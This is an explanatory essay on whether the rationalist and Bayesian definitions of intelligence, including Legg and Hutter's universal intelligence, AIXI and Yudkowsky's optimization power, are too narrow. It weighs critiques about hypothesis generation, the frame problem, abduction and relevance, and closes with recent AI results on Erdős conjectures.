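# Is the rationalist and Bayesian idea of intelligence too narrow?

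## What do rationalists and Bayesians mean by intelligence?

Much of the writing on advanced artificial intelligence rests on the idea that an intelligent agent forms accurate beliefs by weighing evidence according to the rules of probability, and then picks the actions that best serve its goals. This idea draws on statistics, economics and computer science. It has shaped forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ) and of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems and their ability grows rapidly. Critics from philosophy, psychology, cognitive science and AI research itself object that the idea covers only part of intelligence. If they are right, the forecasts may be mistaken for the same reason.

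"Rationalists" here means the present-day community around LessWrong, a web forum that the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, along with others who write about AI in a similar way. Yudkowsky also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The term does not refer here to Descartes, Leibniz and the other philosophers who held, against the empiricists, that reason alone can yield knowledge of the world. Bayesians are a larger and older group of statisticians, philosophers of science and cognitive scientists who treat degrees of belief as probabilities. They are named after the eighteenth-century minister Thomas Bayes. Many of them use Bayesian methods only as tools. Strong Bayesianism makes the ideal Bayesian reasoner the standard for all reasoning, not just statistics. Rationalists tend towards this strong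 view.

They also distinguish epistemic rationality, which is forming beliefs that are accurate given the evidence, from instrumental rationality, which is choosing the actions that best serve the goals one already has. A gambler who wants to get rich and knows the exact odds at roulette, but still plays every night, is epistemically rational without being instrumentally rational.

### One update and one choice

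Bayesian updating means revising the probability of a hypothesis in the light of evidence. Bayes' theorem gives the rule:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The probability of hypothesis H after seeing evidence E equals the probability of E if H is true, times the probability of H before seeing E, divided by the overall probability of E.

Suppose 1% of the people in a screening programme have a disease. The test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who do not. Out of 10,000 people, 100 have the disease, and 80 of them test positive. About 950 of the 9,900 healthy people also test positive. So about 80 of every 1,030 people who test positive, or 7.8%, have the disease. Most people guess a much higher figure because they focus on the 80% and forget how rare the disease is. A second positive result would raise the figure to about 41% if its errors were independent of the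 first test's.

To choose between acts, the standard theory combines beliefs with values by calculating each act's expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a biopsy would reduce the patient's well-being by 1 unit whatever it finds, while waiting would reduce it by 50 units if the patient is ill and not at all if the patient is healthy (these numbers are invented). Before the test, the expected loss from waiting was 0.01 × 50, or 0.5 units, so waiting was the better choice. After the positive test, it is 0.078 × 50, or 3.9 units, so the biopsy is better. A different patient with the same evidence, and therefore the same probability of illness, might put the harm of waiting while ill at 10 units. That patient should wait, because the expected loss is 0.078 × 10, or 0.78 units, which is less than the 1 unit lost from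 a biopsy. Both patients choose rationally under the theory, because it does not constrain what they care about.

### Universal intelligence and AIXI

Several authors have tried to turn this picture of a good reasoner into a definition of intelligence. The most formal attempt is *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the AI researchers Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter. They reviewed psychologists' definitions and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then expressed this definition mathematically.

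The agent, written π, is any rule that takes the history so far and returns the next action, or a probability for each possible action. The environment, written μ, returns an observation and a reward after each action. The reward is a number between 0 and 1. The agent's task is always to collect as much reward as possible, and whoever specifies the environment sets the goal by deciding what earns reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and earns a dollar for each correct guess. The best policy with fair coins is to guess "one" every time. If the coins are biased, a better agent keeps count, notices the bias and changes its guess.

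V(π, μ) stands for the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so that the sums stay finite. E is the set of all such environments that a computer could in principle simulate, coin tosses included. Since there are infinitely many, they cannot all count equally, and this is where simplicity comes in. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference computer. The universal intelligence of the agent is then

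Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

Each extra bit needed to describe an environment halves its weight. Legg and Hutter defend this weighting by appeal to Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, which they think ordinary intelligence tests already rely on. Nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but a test-taker who wrote 58 would lose the mark.

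Suppose there are only two environments, one with a 3-bit description and one with a 10-bit description, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earns full reward in the complex environment and nothing in the simple one scores about 0.001. A mediocre generalist that earns half the reward in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one scores 0.0625, sixty-four times as much. For this reason, Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, below a crude learning program that just keeps a table of which actions have earned reward. They are less sure where to rank people. Because the human brain is specialized for human senses, they allow that a person's universal intelligence might not be very high compared with that of some learning algorithms, so the measure doesn't necessarily favor humans.

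AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, is at the top of the scale. It starts with every computable hypothesis about its environment and gives simpler ones more weight. After each observation, it updates the weights by Bayes' theorem. For every course of action, it then averages the rewards predicted by the hypotheses, according to their weights, and takes the action with the highest expected total. This combines the methods of the screening and biopsy examples and applies them to all possible worlds. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K in general, and even if K were known, searching through the possible futures would take far too long.

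AIXI's first place does not prove that Bayesian reasoning is the best reasoning. Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built to reflect the equations of AIXI, so the agent and the measure share their assumptions, including the preference for simple environments. The order of two agents can even change with the choice of reference computer. It is still a substantial result that AIXI comes to perform optimally in any environment where a general agent can do so at all. But that result does not establish whether the real world resembles a draw from that weighted list.

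### Optimization power

Yudkowsky came at the same target from the side of results. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, starts from a Toyota Corolla. Of all the ways to arrange the car's atoms, almost none make a vehicle, so whoever produced the Corolla hit a very small target in a very large space. Optimization power puts a number on this. List the possible outcomes, or put a measure on them if there are too many to count. Find the share that the agent would rank at least as high as the outcome it actually got. Take one over that share, and then the logarithm to base 2:

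optimization power = log₂ (size of the whole space / size of the part at least as good)

If only one outcome in a million is as good as the one the agent achieved, the answer is log₂ of 1,000,000, or about 20 bits.

The agent's own preferences set the ranking, so one has to know or infer what those preferences are. For Yudkowsky, the inference is worth making if it improves predictions. An observer playing chess against Deep Blue can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win, by attributing to it the goal of winning. Attributing a goal to a coin that always lands heads adds nothing, because "it always lands heads" predicts just as well. The measure also doesn't apply to a process with circular preferences, such as one that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

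A commenter under the post observed that exhaustive search is usually the best optimizer if the number of attempts doesn't matter. Yudkowsky addresses this by dividing the bits of optimization by the resources used. He can therefore call natural selection stupid, although it built the butterfly, because human engineers get results with vastly less time and material. His follow-up, *Measuring Optimization Power*, also from 2008, ends by defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", a short definition that rationalists still quote. "Cross-domain" excludes the chess machine, which can only play chess.

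The economist Robin Hanson was the first to reply to that post, objecting that wealth and power also let people reach unlikely goals. Yudkowsky answered that he did not equate intelligence with raw bits and would say more the next day. According to a later LessWrong summary, *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* divides the bits either by the resources needed or by the optimization that earlier work had already put into the system. Dividing by resources lowers the score of a billionaire who succeeds by spending, but it requires a common unit for time, material, data and computing hardware, which *Optimization* does not define. The measure also depends on the size of the space of outcomes. Doubling the space by adding worthless outcomes gives every agent one more bit, even though no agent does anything better. Fifteen years later, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a post from the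 same community, still compared rival measures and discussed whether optimization has a consistent scale, as information does in bits.

The two definitions also disagree about efficiency, although the LessWrong Wiki treats them as compatible. Yudkowsky considers efficiency part of intelligence, while Legg and Hutter think it "either superfluous, or wrong" to include limits on resources in the definition. They argue that nobody would rate a rat with human-level abilities above a human just because its brain was smaller. They accept that an impossibly large table of ready-made answers, with no thinking behind it, would count as highly intelligent if it performed well enough. Under Yudkowsky's definition, the table would be less intelligent because of its size.

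### Prediction and steering

The most recent definition no longer uses a single number. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Their online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, divides the work of intelligence into predicting the world and steering it towards chosen outcomes. They define intelligence by this work, just as one defines an engine by the motion it produces, because rocket engines and hamster wheels have little in common inside. By this definition, the stock market and the chess program Stockfish both do the work of intelligence in a narrow field, since the market predicts share prices better than nearly any person and Stockfish steers chess games better than any person.

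On their account, predictions can be scored objectively. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of rain is 80%. If the score is simply the probability placed on what then happens, an honest forecast scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68, on average. (The supplement gives 0.64, which leaves out the second term.) Claiming to be certain of rain scores 0.8 on average, so this rule rewards overconfidence. If the score is the logarithm of that probability, an honest forecast has the highest average score, and being certain but wrong scores minus infinity. Unlike other rules that reward honesty, the logarithm also gives a forecaster the same total whether the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground count as one question or two. AI developers train systems on this rule. Two predictors that start from the same information and keep improving should therefore converge, since both are checked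 against the same reality.

Steering doesn't converge in this way, since two equally good generals can fight on opposite sides. Yudkowsky and Soares appeal to the utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. In their rough statement of it, an agent that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes resources or behaves as if it had probabilistic beliefs and a utility function, a scale of how much it values each outcome. (The original theorem takes the probabilities as given; Leonard Savage later derived both together.) Beliefs can be accurate or inaccurate, but the utility function is "a completely free parameter". Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the waste with Aesop's fox, which leaps for the grapes, fails, and decides that they were sour. If it later turns down an easy chance to get them, it has wasted either the earlier leap or the later chance, because it let its failure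 to reach the grapes change its prediction of how they would taste.

The division between prediction and steering is a way of describing a mind, not a claim that the mind has two separate parts. Good prediction often requires steering. For example, a physicist who wants to know how matter behaves has to plan an experiment, build it, and find stronger magnets when the first ones fail.

Some work outside the community has arrived at a similar two-part definition. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compared six definitions, including IQ, reward maximization, learning efficiency and prediction. Chen judged prediction the best of these, but it could not explain how a forecast turns into a benefit. Chen therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict combined with the ability to gain from predictions. The argument is conceptual and has no experiment behind it,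 but it suggests that people can reach a definition close to the rationalists' without sharing their fears about AI.

### Three claims that come apart

Critics tend to attack all this as one doctrine. It contains at least three claims:

(a) Bayesian reasoning is the ideal of belief.

(b) Intelligence serves given goals and does not choose them.

(c) One general scale can rank minds of every kind.

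Yudkowsky holds (a) as an ideal that no real mind reaches. In *Measuring Optimization Power* he grants that nobody can update over all hypotheses or compute exact optimization power, and treats both as a "gold standard" for judging what real minds do instead. An objector therefore has to show that the ideal is wrong, or that a limited mind does better by not imitating it, and not just that people and computers cannot carry out the full calculation. Legg and Hutter are less committed to (a) than their reputation suggests. Their best possible agent is Bayesian, but their definition does not require any particular method, so an agent that never used probabilities could score well. Chen cites the neuroscientists David Knill and Alexandre Pouget for a related claim, that the brain's perceptual systems are broadly Bayesian. This is a hypothesis about how brains work, and either it or (a) could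 be true without the other.

Claim (b) has the widest support. It appears in Legg and Hutter's reward signal, in the preference ordering used to define optimization power, and in the free parameter in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It leads towards the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, also held (b). He defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world, a definition that Legg and Hutter quote. But he added that it comes in varying "kinds and degrees", which is compatible with doubting (c). His own research also relied more on formal logic than on probability.

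Legg and Hutter fully accept (c), and count it as a merit of their measure that it compares agents "on a single scale". The psychologist Arthur Jensen accepted a single general factor in human performance but did not base it on Bayes' theorem. Anne Anastasi, another psychologist in Legg and Hutter's collection, denied that intelligence is a single ability and described it as a composite of the functions a person needs to survive and advance in a particular culture. Her view fits well with much of (b) but poorly with (c). Doubts about (c) are also common in AI research. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) reports that Pat Hayes, a former president of the main American AI society, declined to estimate when human-level AI would arrive because he did not consider the notion meaningful, and that the AI scientist Alan Bundy thought the concept was not well formed. MIRI then offered a working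 definition that it called imprecise but useful.

Someone can accept (a) without accepting (c). One forecaster may be better on weather and another on elections. The logarithmic rule can score both on any fixed list of questions, but which of them predicts better overall depends on how many questions of each kind are on the list. Measuring steering raises the same problem and also requires choosing a destination. Legg and Hutter get a single number by fixing the weights, so any authority their ranking has must come from the argument for those weights.

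### How much the word covers

Yudkowsky uses "intelligence" to mean what any human being has compared with other animals, which includes social skill. People often object that success takes more than intelligence, that politicians and pop stars do better than professors, and that a theory built on probability must be about clever people with poor social lives. This objection assumes a narrower meaning of the word. Yudkowsky answered it years before the book in *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay on MIRI's website, where he mocks it for treating charisma as if it "resided in the kidneys, rather than the brain". To the remark that intelligence is no match for a gun, he replies that guns did not grow on trees, meaning that people had to invent them. The book's supplement makes the same point in *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, which defines intelligence as the property that separates humans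 from mice, not nerds from jocks. This includes an orator's ability to move a crowd to tears and a soldier's ability to aim a rifle well.

Yudkowsky thought psychologists' definitions, by contrast, were too tied to people to be useful. Legg had catalogued 71 definitions of intelligence, and in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) Yudkowsky dismissed the 35 from psychologists and the 18 from dictionaries as black boxes with human parts inside. He preferred some of the 18 from AI researchers, which refer to goals, resources and search.

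The rationalist idea of intelligence is therefore broad, which creates a problem its defenders seldom mention. Charm, marksmanship and physics can all be part of what separates people from mice without coming from one underlying capacity or rising and falling together. *The Power of Intelligence* speaks of "one trick" that cured smallpox, built aeroplanes and tamed fire, and admits that science may not yet agree on how the trick works. But (c) depends on there being one trick, and a list of human achievements cannot establish that. The more abilities the word "intelligence" covers, the more has to be shown before anyone can say that one mind simply has more of it than another.

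"Too narrow" might mean three things. First, it might mean that the idea is wrong about belief, since good reasoning may involve steps that no revision of probabilities captures, such as thinking of a hypothesis that nobody had listed. Second, it might mean that the idea doesn't judge goals. This omission is deliberate, so the critic has to argue that a mind that pursues a worthless goal with great skill lacks some intelligence, and not just decency. Third, it might mean that the idea adds up different kinds of ability and treats the total as an amount of one thing. The reply that charm is in the brain doesn't answer this objection, which is about whether charm and ability in physics can be measured on the same scale.

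## Does Bayesian reasoning explain where new ideas come from?

Bayes' theorem redistributes probability among the hypotheses an agent is already considering, but it doesn't add new ones. Critics think this leaves out much of what makes people intelligent, such as thinking of an explanation nobody had considered or noticing which facts matter to a problem. They think this is the hardest part of thinking, and that it happens before the updating that the theory describes.

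### A list without the truth on it

In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory of gravity predicts. In 1846 he had explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by predicting an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune close to where he told them to look. So he proposed unseen matter again, this time between Mercury and the Sun. Astronomers called the supposed planet Vulcan.

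A Bayesian astronomer might consider only two hypotheses, that Vulcan exists and that the measurements are wrong, and give each a probability of 50%. If a new set of observations has a 0.9 probability of showing the same excess if Vulcan exists, and 0.3 if the earlier measurements were wrong, each set that shows it triples the odds on Vulcan. After five such sets, the odds are 3⁵ to 1, or 243 to 1, which is a probability of 99.6%. Astronomers also search for Vulcan during eclipses and fail to find it. If each search has an 80% chance of missing such a small planet, three failures reduce the odds only to about 124 to 1, still above 99%. The astronomer has applied Bayes' theorem correctly and is almost certain that Vulcan exists, but it does not. Einstein's general theory of relativity, which explained the excess in 1915, was not among the astronomer's hypotheses because nobody had thought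 of it yet.

More data of the same kind would have made things worse. If an agent's list of hypotheses leaves out the true one, then under fairly general conditions, more data makes the agent nearly certain of whichever false hypothesis on the list predicts the data best.

Adding "something else" to the list is a useful reminder to keep thinking, but the entry predicts nothing, and updating its probability would never produce Einstein's equations. Suppose the astronomer gives it 10% and splits the rest evenly. To update, the astronomer needs the probability of seeing the excess again if something else is true, which can't be worked out without saying what the something else is. "Something else" ends at 18% after the five observations if the astronomer picks 0.9, but at about 1% if the astronomer picks 0.5.

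In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour used the same episode to raise another difficulty. Astronomers had known about the excess for more than fifty years when Einstein derived it from his theory. If an agent is already certain of the evidence, P(E) and P(E | H) are both 1, so the theorem gives P(H | E) = P(H), and the theory gains no support. Yet physicists counted the derivation as strong support, and surely they were right. Einstein had learned that his equations implied a fact about Mercury that was already known. An ideal Bayesian never makes that kind of discovery, because it starts out knowing everything its hypotheses imply.

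### Small worlds and the frame problem

Leonard Savage knew that his theory of rational choice required a list of the possible states, acts and outcomes. *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) illustrates this with a cook making an omelette, who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. The egg's two possible states and the three acts make six outcomes, which the cook can list and rank. Such a problem is called a small world, as opposed to a large world, where nobody can list all the possible states, acts or outcomes in advance.

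Savage compared his theory to the proverb "look before you leap". Taken to its limit, he wrote, the proverb would require a person to choose, now, one detailed policy for the whole of life, which he called ridiculous. He thought that even planning a picnic that way was beyond human power. People therefore have to cut a small world out of the large one before they can apply the theory, and Savage admitted that he could give no criteria for how to cut it. He suspected that it was a matter of judgement and experience for which no complete rules exist. (Psychologists who study simple decision rules later built on this distinction.)

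AI researchers met the same difficulty while programming. In 1969 John McCarthy and Pat Hayes were trying to describe actions in formal logic so that a program could plan with them. A rule that painting a block turns it red does not imply that the block stays where it is, so the program needs another rule for that and for every other fact that painting doesn't change. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, it could need close to 100,000 such rules. McCarthy and Hayes called this the frame problem. Logicians have since largely solved the technical version of the problem by finding compact ways to state that facts persist unless something changes them.

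Philosophers took from it the broader question of how a mind finds the few facts that bear on an action without checking all the others. Daniel Dennett imagined a robot that has to pull its spare battery out of a room on a wagon before a bomb explodes. One version works through every consequence of pulling the wagon, and the bomb goes off while it is still establishing that the walls will stay the same colour. Its designers then teach it to ignore irrelevant consequences, but it sits outside the room identifying thousands of them to ignore. A Bayesian robot would be no better off, since somebody has to decide which variables it assigns probabilities to.

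### Strong Bayesianism and its critics

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people close to the rationalist community. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, attacked the Bayesian ideal in *Against strong bayesianism* (2020), first posted on LessWrong as *Against bayesianism*. He accepts Bayesian statistics but disputes Yudkowsky's claim that Bayesian probability theory will explain both the successes and the failures of whatever approximation a real reasoner uses.

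Ngo writes a dialogue in which Alice takes the advice to be more like an ideal Bayesian literally. She asks whether she should consider every sceptical hypothesis, including evil demons, calculate her probabilities to as many digits as possible, and stop testing predictions, since an ideal Bayesian can update just as well after seeing the evidence. Each time, Bob the Bayesian tells her to use common sense. Ngo concludes that Bob's guidance comes mostly from common sense. The remaining advice, such as starting from base rates and changing one's mind often, is good but does not depend on the ideal.

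Yudkowsky replies that finding a hypothesis itself takes evidence, and his example is Einstein. Picking one theory out of 100 million takes about 27 bits of evidence, because each bit halves the number of candidates. Einstein was confident of general relativity before astronomers had tested its new predictions. Yudkowsky infers that Einstein must already have had enough evidence to single it out, and that most of this evidence went into getting the theory onto the list of candidates at all. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, a critical LessWrong post, summarizes the argument as saying that Einstein's reasoning must have had a strictly Bayesian component, or he could not have been correct.

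Ngo's later post, *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024), in effect contains an answer to Yudkowsky. Ngo argues that if every doctorate in fundamental physics had contributed one usable bit towards uniting quantum theory with general relativity, physicists would have finished long ago, since a thousand theses would be enough to pick one theory out of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. In Ngo's view, most scientific work consists of building models, and Bayesianism offers almost no help with that. The two arguments can both be sound, because Yudkowsky's 27 bits are the minimum information anyone needs to find the right theory, not a description of how to build it.

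*Why I'm not a Bayesian* also objects to assigning probabilities to statements that are either true or false. "The Earth is a sphere" is strictly false, but much closer to the truth than "the Earth is flat", and it works well for astronomy and badly for choosing where to ski. Ngo wants to judge whole models by how true they are, though he admits that he cannot define degrees of truth. He keeps Bayesianism as a special case for when people have already built all the relevant models and exactly one is fully correct. One reader replied that a Bayesian can handle all this inside a large probabilistic model, where context fixes what each statement means, but granted that Bayesianism offers little or no guidance on how to build such a model, which was Ngo's main complaint.

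David Chapman, a former AI researcher, had made a similar criticism years earlier. He uses "meta-rationality" to mean the skill of judging which formal method, if any, suits a situation and how to fit the situation to that method. Ngo borrows an example of his in which one person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and another says yes, in the cells of the eggplant. The answer is true but doesn't help someone who is thirsty. Before anyone can assign a probability to there being water in the refrigerator, they have to decide what counts as water, which depends on what they want it for.

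Chapman also argues that probability theory extends only the simplest logic, which joins whole statements with "and", "or" and "not", and doesn't extend the logic of "every" and "some" that science needs. This claim is too strong, because logicians worked out in the 1960s how to assign probabilities to statements containing "every" and "some". However, no program can do this for all of arithmetic while keeping the probabilities consistent with every logical implication.

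The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied to Chapman in *On First Looking Into Chapman's "Pop Bayesianism"* (2013), defending Bayesianism as a general attitude that avoids two common errors: treating every claim as simply true or false, and concluding that nobody can know anything because nothing is certain. People do make both errors, so the attitude is worth teaching. But his defense supports only holding beliefs by degrees, which is a much weaker position than strong Bayesianism, and it does not explain where hypotheses come from. A discussion under one of Chapman's critiques, which a reader quoted to Ngo, reached a similar conclusion, that the practical insights on LessWrong are excellent and people can understand them without the Bayesian framework.

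### Putting every hypothesis on the list

The most ambitious reply is to leave nothing off. Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, is the part of AIXI that forms beliefs. It gives every computable hypothesis μ the weight 2^(−K(μ)), just as Legg and Hutter weight environments. The combined prediction M is the weighted sum of all the individual predictions. Since the true hypothesis is one of the terms,

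M(data) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(data)

Taking logarithms shows that M's total logarithmic score never falls more than K(μ) bits below that of an agent who knew the truth from the start. If the true law of gravity takes 1,000 bits to write down, Solomonoff induction scores at most 1,000 bits less than an agent who always knew the law, however long the observations continue. General relativity would have been on its list of hypotheses in 1859, with a very low weight that later evidence could raise.

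This answers the Vulcan example in principle, but no computer can carry out the calculation. The list also leaves out any world that contains a Solomonoff reasoner, because it includes only computable hypotheses and such a reasoner is not computable.

Ngo thinks Solomonoff induction has a deeper problem than the computation it requires. He compares it to Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's version of the impossibly large table of ready-made answers. If the table held the best action for every sequence of inputs over the next million years, Blockhead would behave exactly like an ideal superintelligence for that long, but nobody would study it to learn how thinking works. Ngo argues that simulating every possible universe and discarding the ones that don't match the observations is also a different kind of process from thinking, though it happens to reach the same answers in the limit.

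A reader objected that nobody makes a car faster by writing thermodynamic equations on its engine either, but a good engine designer still knows about the Carnot engine, which sets the theoretical limit on efficiency. The comparison is limited because engineers can calculate the Carnot limit from two temperatures and measure how far a real engine falls short, while nobody can calculate how far a scientist falls short of Solomonoff induction. Another reader's example of fitting a curve to data might be a closer comparison. A program that fits only straight lines will never suggest a parabola, while one that fits polynomials will. A program with a general enough language can therefore generate hypotheses that nobody wrote down individually, which partly answers the critics. But someone still has to choose the language, and the program needs a practical way to search it.

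Other researchers revise the Bayesian ideal itself. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016, drops the assumption that a reasoner knows all the consequences of its beliefs. It works like a market in mathematical statements, where a share pays one dollar if the statement is true. The traders are computer programs, and the prices serve as probabilities. The method sets prices so that no efficient program can make unlimited profits over time while risking only a limited loss. A share in the claim that some very distant digit of π is 7 should cost about ten cents until someone works out the digit. Such a reasoner can discover, as Einstein did, that its theory implies a fact it already knew, and change its confidence in the theory. The method is computable, though far too slow to use. It also begins with a list of every possible trading program, so it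 handles novelty the way Solomonoff's method does.

*Radical Probabilism*, a LessWrong post by Abram Demski that develops ideas of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, goes further and lets an agent revise its probabilities after more thought without applying Bayes' rule. Demski presents this as a generalization of orthodox Bayesianism. He and Garrabrant have also written about embedded agency, the situation of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about and is too small to contain a complete model of it. They treat this largely as a set of open problems. These are considerable concessions from people who share the rationalists' aims. They still represent beliefs as probabilities but no longer claim that Bayesian updating is the only rational way to change one's mind.

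Even approximating Bayesian reasoning is hard in general, which is a problem for the usual fallback that real minds approximate the ideal. A full table of probabilities for 30 yes-or-no variables has more than a billion entries, and each further variable doubles that number. In the early 1990s, computer scientists proved that exact inference is NP-hard in general, and then that approximate inference is too. This means that every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. In *Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure* (2011), Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij extended these results to the search for the most probable explanation of some evidence, and to several senses of "approximate". The blog post *Some issues with Bayesian epistemology* uses similar grounds to argue against Bayesianism as a standard of good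 reasoning, since processing information takes time, energy and space.

These proofs concern worst cases. Inference can be fast when the problem has the right structure, for example when each variable depends directly on only a few others. Kwisthout and his co-authors recommend that cognitive scientists identify such structural restrictions instead of appealing to approximation in general. A theory of intelligence then has to explain how a mind comes to frame problems so that they have that structure, and Savage could offer no rules for that.

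### Conjecture and abduction

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used the word "abduction" for reasoning from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. In his scheme, someone observes a surprising fact C. If hypothesis A were true, C would be a matter of course. So there is reason to suspect that A is true. Later philosophers pointed out that A already appears in the second step, so the scheme describes why a hypothesis deserves attention but not how anyone comes up with it.

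In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the computer scientist Erik Larson argues that AI has methods for deduction, which derives what premises imply, and for induction, which generalizes from data, but that nobody has a theory of abduction that a programmer could use. He argues that forecasters who treat human-level AI as inevitable are ignoring this gap, though he does not claim to have shown that machines can never perform abduction.

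The physicist David Deutsch rejects induction. Following Karl Popper, he holds that people guess explanations and then criticize them, and that observations help them eliminate guesses but do not produce any. In his 2012 essay *Creative Blocks*, he recalls seeing calendars thousands of times on which the year began with "19". He was not surprised when they changed to "20", because he had an explanation of how calendars work. Simple extrapolation from past cases would have led him to expect "19" again. A Bayesian can reply that the calendar theory also predicted every earlier "19", and so deserved its high probability. That is fair, but the Bayesian is assuming that someone has already thought of the theory.

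Deutsch thinks machines could create explanations, because the laws of physics allow a computer to imitate any physical process, including those in brains. He thinks we lack a philosophical understanding of creativity, and he expected that nobody would build such a machine without one. So the claim that Bayes' theorem does not explain conjecture does not imply that machines cannot conjecture.

### Can a computer work out what is relevant?

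In 2012 the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke, with Timothy Lillicrap and Blake Richards, made a stronger claim. They argued that no general theory of relevance is possible, because relevant things have nothing in common apart from being relevant, just as no trait makes an animal fit in every environment. Biologists can still explain how natural selection produces fitness, and the three hoped to explain relevance realization, the process by which an agent picks out what matters in its situation, in a similar way. In their account, an agent sets opposing strategies, such as exploring and exploiting, in competition and keeps adjusting the balance between them.

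That account is compatible with computers picking out what is relevant. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024), co-authored by Vervaeke, argues that they cannot. Jaeger and colleagues write that an organism lives in a large world, where the features that might matter form no definite set. An algorithm works in a small world by definition, because a programmer has fixed its symbols and operations. An agent that treats finding the relevant features as an optimization problem has to limit the space it searches, but setting those limits is another optimization problem, which needs limits of its own, and so on without end. Rules of thumb don't stop the regress, since an agent must recognize what kind of situation it is in before it can choose a rule. All organisms, even bacteria, pick out what is relevant, so Jaeger and colleagues conclude that the process cannot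 be wholly algorithmic.

The regress is a good argument against the view that an agent chooses every frame by explicit search. It is a weaker argument about computers, because a frame can come from outside the agent's own deliberation. Evolution gave frogs eyes that respond to small, dark, moving things, and no frog had to search for that rule. Training shapes neural networks in a comparable way. Jaeger and colleagues reply that people still supply the frame in machine learning, though indirectly, whereas an organism sets its own goals because it has to keep itself alive. This reply moves the argument from relevance to separate questions about goals and bodies.

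They also accept that an algorithm can mimic relevance realization, though never completely. Forecasts of what AI will be able to do depend on how good the mimicry can get, and the argument sets no limit on that. An online review of *Naturalizing relevance realization* suggests another way around the argument. It points out that Jaeger and colleagues rely on a classical notion of computation, and explores whether less conventional kinds of information processing could solve the problem of relevance.

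### What AI mathematics shows

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a fairly direct test in mathematics. It uses 68 conjectures associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose conjectures whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a leading journal. Tom Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. To succeed, an AI system had to prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Each system had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and a limit of 72 hours. It had no human help or internet access, but it could search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers.

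A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68, and four other models resolved none. Astra reached a total of 5 after further attempts with larger budgets and varying set-ups. Adamczewski and Bloom put the computing cost of all the attempts at more than $220,000. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) web page listed 17 as solved, with or without AI. Many of those solutions came from a large release of proofs by OpenAI that month.

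One of Astra's two results in the fixed-budget run contradicted what Erdős expected. The problem concerns colouring the points of an infinite network so that joined points have different colours. Every finite part of the network can be coloured with two colours after removing a few links, where the number allowed grows very slowly with the size of the part. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that, however slow the growth, the whole network could still need infinitely many colours. Astra proved that if the growth is slow enough, three colours always suffice. The proof removes links in stages until two colours are enough, then works backwards, extending the colouring at each stage. Astra solved the problem in all six attempts, and on a first look Bloom and Adamczewski counted three distinct arguments among the six proofs.

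Astra had to find that chain of stages itself, by coming up with intermediate claims that would lead to the result if they were true. This is close to what Peirce meant by abduction. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, finds that in his own work discovering the right intermediate claims is often much harder than proving them. So machines can now make conjectures, at least on the way to a goal that someone else has set.

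It is harder to establish how new such ideas are. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed may solve even a famous problem. An Ars Technica article reposted by SoylentNews (2026) similarly said that the OpenAI model that disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May had cleverly combined ideas from several fields but had not invented a new technique. But importing a method from another field can also be a change of frame. Quanta Magazine reported that an AI proof from before August used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem, and that related techniques settled other important problems within days.

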